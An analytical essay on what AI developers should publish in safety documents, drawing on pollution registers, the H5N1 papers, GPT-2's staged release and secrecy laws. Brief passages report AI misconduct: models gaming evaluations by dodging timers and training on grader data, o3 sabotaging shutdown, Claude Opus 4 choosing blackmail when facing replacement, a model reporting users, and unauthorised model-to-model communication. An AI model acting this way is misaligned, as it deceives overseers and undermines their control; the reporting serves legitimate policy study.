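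### Public exposure changes a firm's behaviour

Exposure works if people with influence over a firm, such as customers, investors, neighbours or politicians, learn how it is doing and react, and the firm changes its conduct to avoid the consequences. It fails if none of them reacts, or if the firm can improve its published figures more cheaply than its conduct.

The best-known example is the Toxics Release Inventory, the national emissions register on which EPA based its analogy. Larger U.S. manufacturing plants must report annually how much of each listed chemical they release, and EPA has published the figures since 1989. The reporting law set no limits on emissions, yet reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half in about a decade.

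Researchers cannot easily tell how much of that fall came from publicity. They have no comparable national figures from before the register, and no obvious comparison group, because large manufacturers all joined it at about the same time. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and EPA ran a voluntary programme to cut some of the same chemicals.

Economists therefore looked for evidence of each step. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that on the day the register was first published, companies listed in it lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, relative to what general market movements would have predicted. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the firms whose shares fell most then cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. This is decent evidence that exposure matters, though the firms that unpleasantly surprised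 investors may also have had the easiest cuts left to make.

Plants mostly estimate their own releases, so other researchers asked whether the cuts were real. Natan and Miller, in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (1998), traced some of the large reductions to changes in how plants counted their waste. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that concentrations did not always fall as much as the reported emissions. Plants also needn't report below a certain threshold, so a plant that falls just under it seems to have eliminated its emissions. Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could explain as much as 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Some of the national improvement was probably real, but the headline figure almost certainly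 overstates what publicity achieved.

Two later studies had better comparison groups. In the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to start giving customers annual reports on water quality, and the larger ones had to mail them. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that the mailing requirement reduced violations at the larger suppliers by 30–44%, and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

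The other study is closer to the problem of rare accidents. A 2010 law required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although a regulator already published the same records online. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Christensen and colleagues compared these mines with mines the law did not affect. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%. Putting public information where investors would notice it seems to have been enough to improve safety.

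At least one famous result has not held up. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene grades in restaurant windows had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the data in 2019 and found that a large salmonella outbreak before the grades came in had distorted the comparison. Neighbouring counties without new grades showed the same apparent improvement.

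The water and mining studies counted violations and injuries, which are defined the same way for every firm. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and thresholds, so readers can't easily rank them. A developer can also change a threshold, much as a plant can reclassify its waste. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for treating a model as dangerous for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version tracked the threat better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), worried that the new threshold depended only on whether a model could replace scarce human experts and ignored other routes. But Anthropic published a marked-up copy, so critics could see what it had changed.

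Public exposure can still change a specific practice quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with hidden limits on its use for AI research. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had withdrawn the policy by the next day, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". But those critics used the product, and the limits affected them directly. Most possible victims of a biological attack are not customers, and few would notice a weak safeguard.

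Politicians can act for such people. OpenAI acknowledged in a published incident report that in late May 2026 one of its teams had seen models communicating without authorisation but had not escalated the significance of this. The US congressman Greg Casar used the admission to question Anthropic, citing it in a letter in which he pressed the company again on a question it had left unanswered.

### People at risk and other defenders prepare

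To prepare, people need to receive a warning in time, understand it and have the means to act. A family near a chemical plant can learn where to shelter, but a family that learns a new AI model answers virology questions well can do much less, apart from demanding that others act.

For AI and biology, most of the preparation therefore falls to specialists. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card reports a test in which the model tried to design DNA that would both assemble correctly and get past the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. The model could achieve either one, but not both reliably. Those companies can take this as a warning to improve their screening while there is still time. To fix particular gaps, they would need examples of what got through, which a developer can send privately.

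Coordinated disclosure of software flaws works in a similar way, giving a company time to repair its code before the flaw is published. With AI there may be no fix to wait for, because an AI developer can't repair weaknesses in hospitals or vaccine supply.

Publishing safety information late can also defeat the purpose of publishing it. In *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025), the news outlet Transformer criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the results of its safety tests. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had dangerous capabilities or whether Google had tested for them. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that companies should disclose new capabilities closer to when they notice them, rather than waiting for a launch.

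### Researchers replicate and improve the tests

Other researchers can repeat a test if they have the method, the materials and the model. Even a description can help them improve their own tests. Anthropic caught Mythos Preview cheating in two ways it had not seen before in these evaluations. In one task, the model had to make a program run faster, and it moved the work to a part the timer didn't cover. In another, it found the data the grader would use and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded these runs from its final scores and described what had happened. Other evaluators can now check whether their own timers and test data have the same weaknesses.

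Full replication is harder. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, gave Anthropic's model a sequence-design task that it had already set for 57 people. Keeping the task unpublished protects its validity as a test but prevents outsiders from running it. Dyno could run it on other developers' models, which would allow comparisons without publishing the task.

Anthropic's report of August 2026 covers an internal system called Model 2, which the company has no current plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Researchers can learn from this which tests need replacing, but outsiders can't test Model 2 without Anthropic's permission. They can test a released model without the developer's help.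 In May 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow itself to be shut down. Palisade needed access to o3 to find this, but it didn't need OpenAI's safety documents.

### When there is little binding oversight

Transformer argued in 2025 that without binding regulation, transparency was "the only viable check" on AI companies. A chemical regulator can inspect a plant whether or not its neighbours have read the accident plan. If no official has the power to inspect an AI developer, everyone else depends on what the developer chooses to reveal. In Wildeford's words, the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". On this view, secrecy does more harm in AI than in a closely regulated industry, because there is no inspector to find problems the public misses.

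Publication can help outsiders find safety problems, but someone must still be able to act on what they find. Transformer suggested that external experts might have spotted the flaw in OpenAI's tests that allowed the release of a flattering version of GPT-4o, but those experts could not have ordered OpenAI to withdraw it.

Publishing a troubling test result can also bring a company bad publicity that it would have avoided by skipping the test or withholding the result. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. Its testers had placed the model in a fictional company, where it read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. When they prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, the model often chose blackmail. Nolan (2025) explained early in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* that the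 test was fictional, but the headline left this out. Anthropic also faced a backlash on social media over another test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025), Goldman thought other companies would probably respond by disclosing less.

There is little evidence that this happened. Goldman pointed to Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's decision not to publish a card for GPT-4.1, but both came before the reaction to Opus 4. Fortune (2026) noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a system card two months after that reaction, but there is no sign that the backlash was the reason. Anthropic kept publishing unflattering results. Its August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, and Mowshowitz, who disputed many of its arguments, thought better of the company for it, "if we presume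 they are not silently omitting the worst of it". If candour puts a developer at a disadvantage, one remedy is to require all developers to publish the same kinds of results, so that the most open firm no longer stands out.

Very few people can use the detail. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who wants more of it, told readers that people like him "are a minority in the world". A few competent critics can inform everyone else, so a small readership matters less than it seems. But if only a few dozen specialists can use a passage, a developer could send it to them without publishing it.

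A regulator could go further and demand everything in confidence. Such a regulator could have seen Anthropic's questionnaire and found the miscounted answer, as METR did. It could also warn DNA companies or hospitals without alerting anyone else. For finding errors and preparing specialists, confidential reporting may work as well as publication or better, if the regulator has expert staff and the power to act. Confidential reporting is a poor substitute for public pressure, because investors and voters can't react to what they never see. They also can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job. Only GAO's public audit showed how far behind the Justice Department was with its report on chemical plants' security.

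METR's review combined private access with public reporting. Its staff read material that Anthropic would not publish, then published their assessment of the argument and identified which objections depended on private evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let it appear without redactions.

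## What can attackers and rivals learn from a safety document?

Whether a safety document helps someone do harm depends on what it contains and what that person can already do. It might give an attacker a usable method, identify a target, reveal a weak safeguard or just show that something works. It might also save a rival developer some work or end up in the training data of later models.

### Six routes to harm

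When people call a document a recipe or, as Anthropic has in defending its redactions, a roadmap, they usually mean that it gives a usable method. Of all the routes, this one requires the most detail, including the materials, the order of the steps, and what to do when a step fails. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publishing such knowledge makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can apply it but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A new scientific idea helps strong teams that just missed it, working code helps people who couldn't have written it, and a trained model helps people who couldn't have afforded to train one.

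Few documents contain a whole method for causing harm. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) compared a dangerous project to a puzzle whose hardest-to-find pieces are the most hazardous to publish. A safety test could reveal one of those pieces without describing any procedure, for example by showing which step most beginners fail and which tool lets them complete it.

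Choosing a target takes much less skill, but the attacker needs to be able to compare possible targets. That was why the Justice Department worried most about the distances and population figures in the chemical plants' accident estimates. A 2005 paper raised a similar worry about food. It was meant to show how to protect the milk supply, and it calculated that a few grams of botulinum toxin released at a single dairy plant could kill 400,000 people. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal not to publish the paper. The journal published it anyway, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open science makes people safer in the end. For someone who wants to misuse an AI model, a table of refusal rates for different models might serve as a target list.

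An attacker needs to know where a safeguard is weak to exploit it, and sometimes needs the exact words or code that get past it. People with very little skill can use this information because someone else has done the difficult part. Even a description of a defence that works may help an attacker. In 2019 a University of Washington team built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and a detector for its articles. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe considered this a reason not to make such detectors freely available.

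A single sentence can reveal that something works. This is most useful to those with the staff and money to work out how to do it, such as governments. Lewis and colleagues give the example of the Geneva protocols, in which states publicly renounced biological weapons. Japan concluded from them that Western powers thought the weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use its own in the Second World War. But such news helps only those who hadn't already thought of the idea, and by now anyone planning a biological attack has presumably considered asking a chatbot.

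Competing developers can gain from a safety document that reveals trade secrets, such as training methods. Sometimes they gain just from learning that an expensive approach worked. A lone attacker can't use this information, but another company or a state with plenty of computing power can. The developer bears the direct loss. The public is worse off only if the information speeds up a dangerous race or helps someone with weaker safeguards. Hall and colleagues note that companies have long cited trade secrets to argue against openness in computer security, and that greater openness doesn't appear to have crippled the industry.

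The most speculative of these risks is that later models will learn from published safety documents. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include these documents. A later model might then repeat a dangerous detail to a user who would never have found the original. It might also learn how testers recognise cheating, and behave better in tests than elsewhere. Technical details and exact descriptions of tests could create this risk, but a bare score probably wouldn't. One document is a tiny part of the training text, and a developer can filter it out of its own training data but can't make other developers do so. Hall and colleagues raise a related problem about the measures that developers use to train and judge AI systems. Disclosing a measure can make it easier to game, but outsiders who can't see it will understand the system much less well.

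### Weighing attackers against defenders

Most passages that help an attacker also help someone trying to stop him. Publishing a document changes the expected harm by

*H* × (*a* − *d*)

where *H* is the size of the harm, *a* is the rise in its probability because attackers read the document, and *d* is the fall in its probability because defenders act on it. If the result is negative, publishing makes people safer.

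Suppose an attacker could kill 1,000 people by exploiting a fault in the software of hospital drug pumps, and the manufacturer can fix the fault. Publishing the fault raises the probability of an attack by 0.01, because some attackers read about the fault, but lowers the probability by 0.04, because hospitals install the fix. Publishing therefore changes the expected number of deaths by 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.04) = −30.

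Now suppose the weakness lies in something nobody can easily change, such as the layout of a city's underground stations. Publishing again raises the probability by 0.01, but the only defence is a few more guards, who lower it by 0.002. Expected deaths rise by 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.002) = 8. Attackers learn just as much in both cases, and the results differ only because defenders can do less in the second.

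A larger potential harm makes the decision to publish more important, but it doesn't affect whether publishing is right. To justify a redaction, a developer therefore has to show that the passage would help attackers more than defenders, not just that a pandemic would be terrible.

Both probabilities are usually guesses, and small errors can reverse the answer. If *a* for the underground stations were really 0.001, publishing would save one expected life instead of losing eight. Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. Publishing is also irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds information now can still publish it later. But if hospitals would have fixed their pumps this month, each month of delay leaves patients exposed.

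The result can also differ between versions of the same document. Suppose the city shows its findings only to the police and the station managers. They can still post the extra guards, so *d* stays at 0.002, but the chance that an attacker sees a leaked copy adds only 0.0005. The change is then −1.5, so telling a few people is better than telling everyone or no one.

The formula covers only one kind of harm and leaves out other reasons to publish, such as scientific progress or holding a company to account. Someone could accept that a passage slightly raises the risk of an attack and still think the public should see it.

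### Why software's habits may not suit AI

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a debate about whether AI researchers should publish models that could be misused. Both sides borrowed from computer security. OpenAI described the gradual release of its language model GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from the reporting of software flaws. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued against this approach, writing that researchers needed access to such models to guard against malicious uses, as they did in information security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed conclusions that depend on features of software.

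In the formula, *a* depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The value of *d* depends on whether defenders already knew, how many of them will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere.

Software does well on nearly all of these. Programmers can often write a patch (a small correction to the code) within weeks, and it usually removes the flaw completely. Many programs update themselves, and the owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once. Flaws are also common and relatively easy to find, so a capable attacker might well have found one without help.

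In some other fields, defenders can do less with published information. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. He said the only completely effective remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing was normal in computer security, where problems were usually cheap to fix. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because instructions for enriching uranium don't help anyone build a better shelter.

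Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more than the software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit how they deal with each other. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited the fact that employees recognise their boss by his voice, which nobody can patch. A company could try to detect fake voices, but it might have to monitor every call, pay for a lot of computing and put up with false alarms. Warning people to trust less of what they hear or read also has a drawback, because they may stop believing things that are true.

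Shevlane and Dafoe also thought that publication might teach defenders less than it taught attackers. The defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, who might well have had the same insight already. Some attackers are sophisticated too, especially those who work for states, but Shevlane and Dafoe objected to judging all attackers by the most capable ones. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in "a significant fraction of cases", and that this would happen more often than in computer security.

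Shevlane and Dafoe give a good argument against assuming that openness always favours defenders, but it doesn't show that AI safety documents should be secret. They were writing mainly about research that shows people how to build or use a technology, and a test result usually doesn't do that. They also set aside the non-security benefits of openness, although they acknowledged that it helps outsiders hold laboratories to account, which is a large part of a system card's purpose.

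The argument also depends on the kind of harm. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported that Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies and other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before such models became widely available. Programmers could patch these flaws, but there is no comparable repair for a population that lacks immunity to a new virus. A rule for publishing results about hacking may therefore be a poor guide to publishing results about biology.

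### Coordinated disclosure and the H5N1 papers

In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell a program's maker about a flaw before publishing it, to raise *d* before *a* rises. The alternative, full disclosure, is to publish everything immediately, which risks giving attackers a working technique before anyone has a defence.

The private stage gives the maker a head start on fixing the flaw, and later publication informs everyone else it affects. Other programmers can avoid the same mistake, and users can check whether they have installed the patch. A deadline also pressures a maker that would prefer to do nothing. Hall and colleagues describe a widespread belief among security researchers that flaws should be disclosed in stages and eventually made public. Researchers and companies took decades to develop this practice. Companies often used to respond to reports of flaws with legal threats,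 and some still do.

A dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 shows what can happen without such a system. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered the virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

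The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals publish them without certain details, which only researchers who needed those details would receive. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority to control publication. The journals agreed anyway, but *Science* wanted the government to provide a written plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked.

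Fouchier wanted to publish in full. He argued that if health workers in countries with outbreaks knew which mutations to look for, they could act aggressively when one appeared. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he also thought terrorists had much easier options than modifying a flu virus. In effect, he was claiming that *d* was large and *a* was tiny. His opponents thought the genetic sequences would make it much easier to create a dangerous strain, and some thought the teams should never have done the experiments.

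After a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials issued a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of both papers, with more information about how the viruses spread. The board reversed its advice and recommended full publication, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that May.

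The board had decided that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. But one member, the geneticist Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that the board had also found that "they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one.

Someone who finds a software flaw usually knows whom to tell, because one company owns the code and can write the patch. The people who could use the flu papers included vaccine researchers and health workers in many countries, and someone would have had to decide which of them to trust. A delay would also have achieved less. A company can repair its program in a month and make the published flaw almost harmless, but monitoring poultry for a dangerous mutation has no end date, so waiting three months before publishing would have given the world very little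 extra protection.

The board also became involved too late. Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta that September, and anyone following the public argument could learn which studies experts considered most dangerous. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can draw attention to the hazard. They recommend that researchers consider how others might misuse their results before starting the work. An AI developer could likewise decide, before running a test, what it will publish about it.

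Lewis and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers did manage to withhold the details. In 2013 a team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. The researchers kept the genetic sequence out of public databases because no treatment existed, but this also limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they disputed both the reported difference in sequence and the claim that antitoxins failed. The secrecy had probably protected the public from a smaller threat than first reported, and it had delayed that discovery.

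### The case against secrecy

The case against secrecy starts from Kerckhoffs's principle for military ciphers, which the mathematician Claude Shannon later restated as "The enemy knows the system being used". A designer who assumes this has to avoid the mistake of relying mainly on concealment, which computer scientists call "security by obscurity".

Hall and colleagues use the history of anonymous data to illustrate the value of published attacks. Companies and public bodies used to publish sensitive records with the names removed, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Some researchers had doubts, but practice changed only after others identified people in data from companies such as AOL and Netflix. Organisations now seem more reluctant to publish such data. The history also supports caution, because nobody could withdraw the records that were already public.

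Kerckhoffs's principle works best for things that people design and can redesign. If an enemy steals a cipher's secret key, its owner can choose another. Similarly, an AI developer can retrain a classifier that has a known weakness. If a safeguard would fail as soon as the public read a general description of it, secrecy would hide the weakness without fixing it. But people didn't design the human immune system and can't replace it after someone publishes a way around it. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may have more in common with biosecurity than with computer security, because its weaknesses are similarly hard to fix.

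Independent rediscovery is another argument against secrecy. If attackers would soon find the information themselves, publishing it adds little to *a*, while withholding it still deprives defenders of all of *d*. The strength of this argument depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues think that people can share an easily discovered hazard widely when the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, who probably know about it already. When there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may never make even an easy discovery on their own.

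A common, looser version of the argument is that someone else will publish the information anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this, since everyone can use the same excuse, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* applies similar reasoning to information that is already public. It leaves out some citations because, although each new one seems almost harmless, together they make dangerous details easy to find. That makes sense for obscure technical details, but much less for widely reported facts.

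### GPT-2 and the short life of a secret

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. It released them in stages over the next nine months, ending in November with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters.

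Others had built similar models before then, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, describes several. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy, partly to show how easy it was. A student at the Technical University of Munich also made one but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. The University of Washington released Grover, and Salesforce released its own language model.

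OpenAI had withheld the large trained models but had already described how they worked and released a small one. A capable team therefore knew the method and mostly lacked the computing power to train a bigger version, a barrier low enough for students to overcome. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI released them. Each new copy reduced what an attacker could gain from OpenAI's version, and therefore the benefit of withholding it.

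The delay still had some uses. OpenAI published samples of the models' writing so that others could train detectors. It also gave early access to four universities and research centres, which studied how readily people believed the text, how extremists might use it, and how to detect it. But the engineer Chip Huyen said at the time that staged release wasn't particularly useful for work that was "very easily replicable", though it might set a precedent.

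The widespread misuse that OpenAI feared didn't happen. The delay may have helped, or OpenAI may have overestimated the danger, and we can't tell which from a single case. Secrets can also be lost through leaks, not only through copying. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's computers before releasing the model itself. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

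A secret may last longer when the withheld piece is harder to reproduce. Few students could pay to train a leading model today. But a developer shouldn't assume that withholding information will keep others from gaining a capability for long, especially once it has announced that the capability exists. It needs to decide what defenders will do with the time that withholding gives them.

### What attackers are known to have read

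The values of *a* in the invented cases were not based on data, and real values are very hard to find. The closest thing to direct evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, sent to a colleague in April 1999 after reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that his side had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", since Western officials kept worrying in public about how easy they were to make. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington.

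This is good evidence that public warnings can create an attention hazard, but it doesn't quite show that safety documents do, since Zawahiri was probably reacting to politicians and the press. A former director of the CIA thought an attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 had aroused the group's interest instead. The programme that followed went badly. It began with a budget of a few thousand dollars, and its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. Public attention gave al-Qaeda's leaders the ambition, but they still needed specialists and materials to pursue it.

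There is better evidence about ordinary criminals. In *The Impact of Public Information on Phishing Attack and Defense*, Moore and Clayton (2011) studied the logs of websites that criminals had broken into and used for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords). At least 18% of the break-ins started with a web search for vulnerable sites, so some attackers do use public information to choose targets. But criminals returned less often to sites on a public blacklist than to sites that only closed groups of specialists knew about. Perhaps the owners of publicly listed sites were more likely to find out and repair them. The two groups of sites may also have differed in other ways.

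After announcing GPT-2, OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found discussions of misuse, but no direct misuse. They thought media coverage had prompted the discussions, which had declined by mid-May. The participants didn't seem to understand the technology well enough to do much with it. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that governments and skilled criminals are much harder to observe.

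None of these cases involves an attacker reading an AI developer's evaluation or system card, so developers can't use them to estimate how much a particular paragraph would help an attacker. The lack of such a case doesn't show that the risk is zero, because a careful attacker has no reason to reveal what he has read. Developers could collect better evidence by checking whether the people they ban for seeking help with weapons had quoted a system card or copied its descriptions of tests. That would miss anyone who read the card and then used another company's model.

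## Should disclosure be a crime?

A redaction works only if everyone who has read the full document keeps the removed text secret. AI developers mostly rely on contracts for this. Governments sometimes go further and make disclosure a crime, as the United States did in 1999 for officials who release chemical plants' accident estimates.

That law is one of the mildest of its kind. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is much harsher. It restricts information about nuclear weapons and materials, known as Restricted Data, and contains separate offences in the U.S. Code for the general public (*Communication of Restricted Data*) and for insiders such as government employees and contractors (*Disclosure of Restricted Data*). The Homeland Security Act of 2002 protects what companies voluntarily tell the government about critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Its penalty is now in title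 6 of the U.S. Code (2024). In Britain, section 79 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* covers the security of nuclear sites. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, published *Protection of official data* (2020), which proposed changes to Britain's offences for leaking official secrets.

| Law or proposal | Whom it binds | What information | What a prosecutor must prove | Defences and exceptions |
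|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical-safety Act, 1999 | Officials, contractors, emergency planners, approved researchers | Accident estimates in the form of a plan or EPA's database; rankings of named plants | Wilful disclosure, but no harm | The plant has already published the information |
| Atomic Energy Act, general offence | Anyone | Restricted Data | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation, or "reason to believe" the data will be used that way | None in the section |
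| Atomic Energy Act, insider offence | Current and former government employees, contractors and licensees | Restricted Data | Knowing disclosure to an unauthorised person, but no harm | Disclosure to authorised people |
| Homeland Security Act, 2002 | Federal officers and employees | Infrastructure information that a company volunteered and marked for protection | Knowing, unauthorised disclosure, but no harm | Disclosure to Congress or its auditors; information obtained independently |
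| UK Act of 2001, section 79 | Anyone | Anything whose disclosure "might prejudice" nuclear security | Intention to prejudice security, or recklessness | None in the section |
| Law Commission, for officials and contractors | Government employees and contractors | Official information in fields such as defence | A guilty state of mind, such as knowing that disclosure would cause damage | Public interest |
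| Law Commission, for everyone else | Anyone | Official information that someone leaked or shared in confidence | Damage | Public interest |

### Insiders and everyone else

The 1999 Act restricted only a list of "covered persons", so a newspaper that got a plant's plan from one of them could print it without committing this offence. The Homeland Security Act's criminal penalty is narrower still. It applies only to federal officers and employees, although state officials who receive the same information mustn't release it either.

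There is a fair reason to be stricter with insiders: they chose the job, they know the material is protected, and they have it only because someone trusted them. The 1999 Act requires the government to warn covered persons about the restrictions and penalties when it gives them the information. The Law Commission notes that under European human rights law a state may limit public servants' speech more than journalists', because public servants owe a duty of "loyalty, reserve and discretion". An external evaluator's staff fall somewhere between public servants and journalists, because they don't work for the state but do accept confidentiality in return for access the public doesn't have.

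The Atomic Energy Act's general offence applies to people who disclose Restricted Data, whether they obtained it "lawfully or unlawfully". Restricted Data includes "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government file. A test of whether an AI model can help design a nuclear weapon might well contain Restricted Data, and an evaluator's employee who published it could then face prosecution even if her contract allowed publication.

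The other American laws define secret information more narrowly. The Homeland Security Act protects information only if a company volunteered it and marked it for protection. A company can't use the Act to hide what it has to file anyway, since statements it makes to obtain a licence or during regulatory proceedings don't count as voluntary. The 1999 Act restricts only the official plan and database, and EPA and the Department of Justice told local officials that sharing the same data in another form "is not illegal".

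An AI law could borrow that idea. It could punish someone for publishing the prompts that got past a safeguard, or the full set of test questions, but let staff report in their own words that the safeguard fails. Attackers would not get the material that saves them the most work, and the public would still learn about the problem. The distinction would not always be clear, because a skilled reader can work out how to reproduce a failure from a good description of it.

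### What a prosecutor has to prove

When a law doesn't require proof of harm, the penalty ought to be light, as it is in the 1999 Act, which punishes offenders with a fine but not prison. Disclosing each plant's analysis counts as a separate offence, and nobody can be fined more than $1 million for a year's violations. The Homeland Security Act doesn't require proof of harm either, but it allows up to a year in prison and requires the offender's removal from their job.

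The Atomic Energy Act's general offence depends on what the person intended or had reason to expect. Someone who discloses Restricted Data in order to injure the United States can go to prison for life, while someone who had "reason to believe" that others would use it for that purpose faces up to ten years. The insider offence requires only that the person knowingly gave the data to someone not authorised to receive it and had reason to know it was Restricted Data.

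Section 79 of the British Act carries up to seven years in prison. It covers any disclosure that "might prejudice" the security of a nuclear site, which is a very low threshold. A campaigner who posts a photograph of a hole in a site's fence could meet it, because an intruder could use the hole. Even if he doesn't want that to happen, recklessness is enough, which in English law generally means knowing about a risk and unreasonably taking it. Section 79 contains no defence for exposing bad security, so if the operator had ignored his letters for months, his best argument would probably be that this made posting the picture reasonable. The neighbouring offence, on uranium enrichment technology, is more flexible because Parliament allowed the government to create defences by regulation and to authorise disclosures that would otherwise be criminal.

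Requiring prosecutors to prove damage protects people who reveal harmless secrets, but it can make trials difficult. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 requires such proof for most leaks by government employees and contractors. Prosecutors may have to explain in open court why the information mattered, and so reveal more secrets. The Law Commission therefore recommended dropping the requirement for these insiders and judging them instead by what they knew or believed when they disclosed the information, though it left the exact test to Parliament. It would keep the requirement for civilians.

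Prosecutors would have the same problem in a case about AI. To prove that a sentence about a faulty safeguard helped attackers, they might have to show a jury how the attack works. A judge could close part of the hearing, but then the public couldn't easily tell whether the government was protecting people or a company.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known attempt to use the Atomic Energy Act against a publisher involved *The Progressive*, a small left-wing American magazine. In February 1979 the magazine sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, about how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government went to court.

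In this civil case, the government asked a judge to block the article before publication, which lawyers call prior restraint. American courts strongly presume that prior restraint is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the war in Vietnam. But in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted the government a preliminary injunction. Judge Robert Warren thought the Pentagon Papers were different because they described events at least three years old, and the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. In the *Progressive* case, a specific law also prohibited disclosure.

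The magazine argued that the article used only facts that any diligent person could find. Warren accepted that some of the information was public, but he couldn't find some of the article's concepts elsewhere. He also thought it took skill to recognise which public facts mattered and put them together. As an example, he mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The Justice Department later made the same aggregation argument about the chemical database.

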